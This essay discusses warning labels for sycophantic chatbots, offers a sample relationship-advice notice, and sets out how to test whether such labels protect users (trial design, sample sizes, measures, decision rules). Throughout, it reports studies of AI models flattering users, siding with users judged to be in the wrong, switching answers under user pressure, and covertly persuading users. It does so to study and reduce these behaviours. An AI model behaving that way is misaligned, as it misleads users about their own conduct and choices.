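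The sycophancy labels also made people slightly less willing to use the chatbot again, which would reduce their exposure to it. If enough users left, the developer would have a commercial reason to make the model less sycophantic, which would counter what Cheng and colleagues call perverse incentives to train models for sycophancy.

But driving users away from a chatbot is a benefit only if the chatbot is biased. Sah and Feiler (2020) ran six experiments in which advisors gave good advice, and found that people still penalised those who disclosed a possible conflict of interest. If every chatbot carries the same label, users will also penalise companies whose models are unbiased.

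The main argument against labels is that a regulator or parent who sees a banner on every chatbot may think the problem is under control. Ibrahim and colleagues call this a false sense of protection. Labels also shift responsibility from the company to the user. After a bad outcome, the company can say it warned the user, even though heeding the warning required something most people in the experiments couldn't do. Loewenstein and colleagues therefore insist that disclosure shouldn't replace efforts to remove the conflict of interest.

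Labels seem worth having for sycophantic chatbots, as long as the law doesn't treat them as a defence or accept them in place of a better model. The case is stronger for political chatbots, because the warnings reduced their influence. It would be better to require sellers' chatbots to describe every product fairly, with labels as a supplement.

### A notice for a relationship-advice chat

A company that wanted to go beyond the existing banners could show this notice before the chat:

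> This chatbot has only your side of the story. Its developer trained it on people's ratings, and people like agreement, so it tends to take your side. In independent tests, it sided with 5 in 10 people whom others had judged to be in the wrong. If the other person had asked, it might have agreed with them too. If it disagrees with you, take that seriously. Before you act, ask it to tell the story as the other person would.

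| Phrase | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| "hears only your side" | People forget evidence they can't see, and a short reminder helped in Enke's experiment. |
| "trained it on people's ratings" | This is the nearest honest equivalent of the campaign card's statement of intent. |
| "tends to take your side" | The tested labels used "may", which a user can easily take to mean "rarely". |
| "independent tests" | Advisees resisted bad advice better when the disclosure came from someone other than the advisor. |
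| "5 in 10" | Users need to know the size of a bias to correct it. The figure would also improve with the model, which gives the developer a reason to improve it. |
| "might have agreed with them too" | The user can doubt the chatbot's agreement without having to find a mistake in its answer. |
| "If it disagrees with you, take that seriously" | In the calculations based on Chandra and colleagues' model, a user who distrusted every reply equally still became sure of a false claim. |
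| "tell the story as the other person would" | Suspicion alone doesn't supply the missing side. A short prompt also protected users against sponsored recommendations in twelve models. |

The "5 in 10" is only an example, based on the average for the eleven models Cheng and colleagues tested. Each company would have to use the current figure for its own model, and an outside tester would have to measure it.

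The notice is longer than the sycophancy labels, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that adding a sentence about harm achieved little. The extra words here instead explain how to read an answer and what to do next. People might still skip them, so a company could keep the notice on the screen for at least ten seconds, as the British experiment did with its card. It could then repeat the notice's last sentence when the user asks for help with a message to the other person.

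That last sentence is probably the most useful part of the notice, but also the least certain to work. The chatbot would have to reconstruct the sister's account from what the user wrote, so it might produce a weak version that is easy to dismiss. A company should test the notice against a simpler one before relying on it. It could also give some users the sister's real account to see how much the chatbot's version leaves out.

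## How to test whether a warning protects people in a chat

To test whether a warning like the sample one protects people, researchers need two chatbots, one sycophantic and one neutral. Each participant talks to one of them, either with the warning or without it, which makes four groups. In their banner experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues ran only the two groups that used the sycophantic chatbot.

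### Two chatbots, with and without a warning

Suppose the participants have all quarrelled with somebody and, after the chat, rate how far they were in the right on a scale from 1 to 7. The four averages give three quantities:

- the sycophancy effect, which is the average after the sycophantic chatbot minus the average after the neutral one, both without a warning;
- the warning effect, which is the average with the warning minus the average without it, calculated separately for each chatbot;
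- the share of harm removed, which is the fall in ratings that the warning causes with the sycophantic chatbot, divided by the sycophancy effect.

The numbers below are invented. Before the chat, the participants rate themselves 4.9 on average. Without a warning, the sycophantic chatbot raises this to 5.2, and the neutral one, which brings up the other person's side, lowers it to 4.6. The sycophancy effect is the difference between these two ratings, 0.6.

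| | After the sycophantic chatbot | After the neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Label A | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Label B | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Label C | 4.9 | 4.3 |

*Invented average ratings of being in the right.*

With the sycophantic chatbot, every label lowers the rating by 0.3, which removes half of the harm. Without the neutral groups, the labels would look equally good, but only label A protects people. Its readers resisted the sycophantic answers and still learned from the neutral ones. Label B's readers ignored both chatbots and kept their original opinions, so they missed good advice. Label C's readers became less sure of themselves whichever chatbot they used, perhaps because the label made them feel modest or because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

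Statisticians would usually test such a design for an interaction, which is a difference between the two warning effects. That test would reveal the problem with label C, which has the same effect with both chatbots. But the interaction is larger for label B (0.6) than for label A (0.3), so a researcher who looked only at its size would pick the label that removes the benefit of good advice. It is safer to examine the two effects separately and require a clear benefit with the sycophantic chatbot and little change with the neutral one.

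The example assumes that the neutral chatbot brings people closer to the truth, but researchers would have to check this in a real quarrel. They could recruit both people involved and have independent readers judge the dispute from the two accounts. They could also repeat the experiment with questions that have known answers.

An ordinary assistant can't serve as the neutral chatbot because it already agrees with users too readily. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built a neutral one in two steps. GPT-4o answered without any instruction about which side to take, then a second call to a language model removed any remaining validating language. The sycophantic version used the same model and the same instructions about tone and format. The researchers checked the difference between the two versions with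 benchmarks, an AI judge and participants' own ratings.

The evidence is mixed on whether warnings weaken good advice. Partisan warnings weakened an economics chatbot's corrections by about a quarter. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports a less worrying result for a chatbot that argued against conspiracy beliefs. Among participants who read a notice that the AI would try to persuade them, belief fell by 9.1 points, about 1.8 points less than without the notice. The paper's statistical test favours no difference. But the 95% interval runs from 6.1 points less to 2.5 points more. Without the notice, belief fell by only about 11 points, so the notice could still have removed more than half of the correction.

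### What to measure

| Measure | How to collect it | Does it show protection? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Ratings before and after the chat | Yes, if warned people end up closer to an independent judgement |
| Weight of advice | First estimate, advice, final estimate | Only if people give less weight to biased advice and as much as before to good advice |
| Real choices | Decisions that cost or earn participants money | Yes, if the choices are better for them |
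| Repair | A survey weeks later about what they did | Yes, where they were partly at fault |
| Detection | Participants mark the answers they think are biased | No, but it helps explain the other results |
| Perception | Ratings of trust, objectivity and quality | No |
| Return to the product | Later use of the chatbot | Not by itself |

Researchers should compare beliefs between groups, as Orchinik and Rand did, because ratings can drift without any persuasion.

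The weight of advice works well when answers are numbers. If a user first values a jar at 15 dollars, receives advice of 24 and settles on 19, she has moved 4 of the 9 dollars towards the advice, a weight of 4/9, or 0.44. If the jar is worth 18 dollars, the move brought her closer to the true value, so a lower weight isn't always better. To compare good with bad advice, researchers have to control which answer the chatbot defends. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) did this by instructing an assistant to argue for one answer, correct or not, and never to change it.

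The measure suits a shop's chatbot better than a sycophantic one. If the advisee says 15 dollars and the chatbot agrees, the distance between her estimate and the advice is zero, so the weight is undefined. The chatbot may still have influenced her by making her more certain. To study sycophancy, researchers should ask people how confident they are or what range they think contains the answer.

Choices with money at stake are a stronger test than ratings. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) asked 450 people to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how they divided the money.

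A quarrel has no obvious outcome to bet on, but researchers could pay participants for correctly predicting how independent readers will judge it. Someone could then pretend to doubt herself without losing anything, but anyone who remained wrongly convinced she was right would lose the bonus. A participant's prediction might still differ from her own rating, because she can think the readers are wrong.

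Ibrahim and colleagues measured repair only by people's intentions, which they don't always carry out. A follow-up survey should ask participants whether they apologised or changed anything. If the other person also agreed to take part, the survey should ask them too. More apologies are not always better, because someone who was badly treated may be right not to apologise. A label that pushed them into apologising would have done harm.

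A test of detection needs answers from both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that unwarned users mark 30% of sycophantic answers and 10% of neutral ones as biased, while warned users mark 50% and 30%. The warning has made users more suspicious of both chatbots, but the gap is still 20 percentage points, so they are hardly better at telling the two apart. Users who do notice sycophancy may welcome it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' discussions of ChatGPT and found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5% of them and positive feelings about it in about 10%.

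Perception scales have another problem in tests of warnings, because their items can resemble the warning itself. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, developed a six-item scale of perceived sycophancy and tested it on about 1,000 people. In one item, participants say whether the assistant would have agreed "even if my actions were clearly in the wrong." The sycophancy labels use almost the same wording, so a participant could agree with the item just because she remembers the label.

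Whether people return to a chatbot is an ambiguous measure too, because a warning can drive them away from a good one. Letting people choose between chatbots would be more informative. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report that when 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best. Researchers could repeat this with an accurate label on each chatbot and see whether fewer people choose the sycophantic one.

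### How many people a trial needs

The usual standard is 80% power, which means that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size if the effect is real. For a comparison of two groups, the number of people per group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*².

The 1.96 comes from using 95% confidence and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power. With *d* = 0.15, this gives about 700.

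| What the trial should be able to show | People per group |
|---|---|
| A warning effect of *d* = 0.15 with one chatbot | 700 |
| That a warning with no true effect lies within ±0.15 | 760 |
| A difference of 0.15 between the two warning effects | 1,400 |
| That a warning with no true effect lies within ±0.10 | 1,700 |

The equivalence tests need somewhat more people because they have to show that the effect is both above the lower bound and below the upper one. Testing an interaction takes twice as many people per group as testing a single warning effect of the same size, because the estimate combines the chance errors of four averages instead of two. With four groups of 1,400, the experiment would need 5,600 people.

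Bounds of ±0.15 may be too loose for the neutral chatbot. In the invented example, that chatbot lowers people's ratings by 0.3 points, which is a *d* of 0.2 if the standard deviation is 1.5 points. A label could remove most of this benefit and still stay within the bounds. Bounds of ±0.10 would limit the loss to half of the benefit but require about 1,700 people per group, or 6,800 in all.

A trial of that size would also give a fairly precise estimate of the share of harm removed. For label A, the estimate would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 65%. If the sycophancy effect were half as large, the interval would be roughly twice as wide. Researchers should therefore run a small study of the two chatbots first, and then set the smallest worthwhile benefit as a share of the harm, because a fixed *d* of 0.15 could be a small part of one harm and larger than another.

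Asking participants for a rating before the chat can greatly reduce the sample needed. If the first rating has a correlation of 0.7 with the final one, adjusting for it roughly halves the sample, from 1,700 people per group to fewer than 900. But people who have just committed to a rating may defend it. A trial could leave out the first question for some participants and see whether the warning works differently for them.

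### Testing the model's answers

Researchers can test whether a warning in a model's instructions changes the model's answers by sending identical messages with and without the warning and scoring both sets of answers for sycophancy.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran a test at Meta that would be easy to adapt. They prepared 3,298 messages designed to elicit sycophancy and labelled each by whether the user's claim was, for example, false or contested. Their main score counts agreement only where the claim needed correcting, so a model isn't penalised for agreeing with a user who is right.

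They then tested 14 models with and without extra text before each message. A one-paragraph profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect, but a long conversation about mathematics and science lowered agreement by about 1.5 points. Because even unrelated text can have a small effect, a test should compare the warning with both no notice and an unrelated notice of the same length, such as one about privacy.

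The score also has to reflect overcorrection. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged between two parties, one of whom was the user. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 became significantly biased against the user, while a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, remained strongly biased in the user's favour. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, reports a similar result for eight recent models. Telling them to prioritise accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but they also withheld warranted validation more often. Publishing only the sycophancy score would hide the second change.

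Failure rates also vary by chance. In *FIGS*, the sycophancy failure rates moved by 3 to 5 percentage points when the researchers repeated their tests. A 3-point drop in a single run is therefore very weak evidence that the warning works.

Tests that use one neutral prompt may underestimate sycophancy, according to *SyPS* (2026), because real users often express confidence or distress, or ask for validation. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a stated preference. They asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, putting each question to each model 30 times, and kept the topics on which a model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. They then asked again in new conversations in which the user preferred the opposite answer. The models switched sides in 5% to 56% of the answers. This method doesn't require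 a correct answer, but it doesn't detect a model that keeps its opinion and only becomes more flattering.

For subtler behaviour, researchers can use the eight-item questionnaire from *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), which measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. They should report the three scores separately, because people trusted chatbots less when they seemed obsequious but more when they seemed excited. If a warning made a model less obsequious but more excited, a total score could hide both changes. The human raters in the study read other people's conversations, and may have noticed things they would have missed in their own.

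AI raters are cheaper than human raters, but their ratings aren't interchangeable with people's. On the five-point social sycophancy scale, people rated sycophantic chatbots 1.0 to 1.4 points higher than less sycophantic ones, while three AI models rated them 2.0 to 2.4 points higher. Yu and Rau also found that AI raters ranked five levels of validation in the same order as people but used the scale differently. Researchers should use the same AI rater for answers given with and without the warning, hide from it which are which, and check a sample of its ratings against human ratings.

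Even a good benchmark can't replace the experiment on users. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with a simulated user who pressed them to accept wrong answers. The version instructed to be accurate ended up correct 81.9% of the time, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. But when 200 people discussed policies with these chatbots, they changed their opinion ratings in 36% to 39% of discussions, whichever version they used. The study was too small to rule out modest differences, and policy debates have no correct answer. Still, a warning that improves a model's score may have little effect on its users' opinions.

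### Answers meant to please the researcher

Participants who see a warning about sycophancy can easily guess that the researcher hopes they will become less sure of themselves, and they may lower their ratings just to be cooperative. The neutral groups help detect this, because cooperative participants should lower their ratings with both chatbots, as they did with label C.

Researchers can also make the purpose harder to guess. Groups without the warning could see an ordinary notice of the same size, and questions about the quarrel could appear among unrelated questions in a separate survey. To measure the effect of politeness directly, researchers could tell another group, which sees no warning, that they expect low ratings. If that lowers ratings by 0.05 points and the warning lowers them by 0.3, politeness probably explains little of the warning's effect.

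### Repeated warnings and lasting effects

A warning banner that works in the first chat may no longer work by the twelfth day. The three-week trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues is a good model for testing this, although it included no warnings. They recruited 1,400 Americans and assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The chatbot users had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The trial found a difference that a single chat could not have shown. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

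To test whether repeating the warning matters, researchers could show it to one group in every conversation, to another only in the first, and to a third never, using both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot. If the benefit disappears over time even among people who see the warning in every conversation, they have probably stopped paying attention to it. Researchers could change the wording halfway through to see whether people start paying attention again.

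People also drop out of long trials. In the three-week study, 15.7% of chatbot users didn't complete all 12 conversations. At that rate, researchers must start with about 2,000 people per group to end with 1,700. They also have to check whether the warning itself makes people leave, because those who stay may be the ones who never minded the flattery.

Researchers should survey participants again some time after the last conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of a chatbot's immediate effect on political opinions remained after a month. A warning's effect could fade faster. If people remember the chatbot's arguments but forget why they distrusted them, the warned group could move back towards the chatbot's position, and a trial that ended on the first day would overstate how well the warning protects people.

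Real use may also differ from any assigned conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved their opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot can't force people into a persuasive conversation.

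That conclusion may not extend to sycophancy, because people choose to bring their quarrels to a chatbot, and a sycophantic one supports their view instead of opposing it. A trial should let people use the chatbot as they normally would and record how often they ask for the kind of advice the warning concerns. Frequency matters because a label that removes a tenth of the harm from a daily conversation is worth more than one that removes half the harm from a yearly conversation.

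### People at greater risk

An average can hide serious harm to a small group. The three-week trial found no sign that sycophancy affected people differently if they had weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. This is mildly reassuring, but the trial wasn't designed for people in a mental health crisis, and it included only adults.

Making a general trial larger is an inefficient way to study vulnerable groups. If 10% of participants belong to such a group, a trial with 1,700 people per arm includes only 170 of them in each arm, enough to detect an effect of about *d* = 0.3 but not 0.15. Researchers would have to recruit vulnerable people specifically, involve clinicians, and set a rule for stopping the trial early.

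Researchers shouldn't assign vulnerable people to an especially sycophantic chatbot. They could instead compare an ordinary commercial chatbot with a less sycophantic version, each with and without the warning, so that nobody receives anything worse than what is already on sale. The trial should measure distress and whether people seek help elsewhere, because some users value ChatGPT for therapeutic support, and a warning that drives them away could leave them with none.

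### Trials that only providers can run

Field effects can be too small for academic experiments to detect. If a chatbot's bias has an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, a trial would need about 54,000 people per group to detect that a warning halves it. Only a company with millions of users could easily run a trial that large.

A provider could randomly assign accounts to see the warning or not, and independently assign them to the current model or a less sycophantic one. It should assign whole accounts rather than single conversations, because a user who sees the warning in one conversation may remember it in the next. It could measure later use from its own records, but it would need to survey consenting users about their beliefs and whether they had repaired quarrels. To separate the warning's effect on users from its effect on the model, the provider should keep the warning's text out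 of the model's instructions in at least one group.

Only a provider can properly test the notification that the US attorneys general asked for, which would tell users that they had received a harmful sycophantic answer, and detecting such answers is still a serious obstacle. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to recognise answers in which a model had switched sides to please the user. The best program was right about 65% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and it did worse on models it had not been trained on. If 20 of every 100 answers were sycophantic and the program were right about 65% of both kinds, it would flag 13 of the 20 sycophantic answers and 28 of the other 80, so about two-thirds of the notifications would be false alarms. These programs were given only the answer, so a provider could do better by also using the user's message or by asking the model the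 same question in neutral terms.

The company has a commercial interest in the result, particularly if an effective warning reduces use. It should publicly register the measures and analysis plan before the trial, give independent researchers access to the data, and commit to publishing whatever they find.

### Results that would decide what happens to a label

Researchers and regulators should agree on the consequences before anyone sees the data. The following is one reasonable set of rules for a trial with about 1,700 people per group.

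| Decision | Result that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Require the label | It removes at least a third of the harm to beliefs, with a confidence interval that excludes zero, and improves a real choice or later behaviour. The neutral chatbot's users keep at least half of its benefit. The protection lasts at least three weeks. |
| Change the label and test it again | It protects people at first but fades, makes them ignore good advice, or improves beliefs without improving behaviour. |
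| Drop the label as a protective measure | The confidence interval rules out removing as much as a third of the harm, or people are clearly worse off with the label. |

The thresholds are a matter of judgement. Banners cost little, so a regulator might accept a benefit smaller than a third, but a lower threshold makes it easier for a company to offer a weak label instead of a better model. If the intervals are too wide for the results to fit any of these rows, the trial should continue with more people.

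The trial could realistically lead to any of the three decisions. If a label did nothing and the sycophancy effect were *d* = 0.4, as in the invented example, the confidence interval would typically rule out a reduction in harm of more than about 17%. The rules don't include changes in trust, perceived objectivity or detection, though these can help a designer decide what to change.

The company should use the test of the model's answers to decide separately whether to include the label's text in the model's instructions. If the label helps users but makes the model more sycophantic when included there, the company should show it only on the screen.
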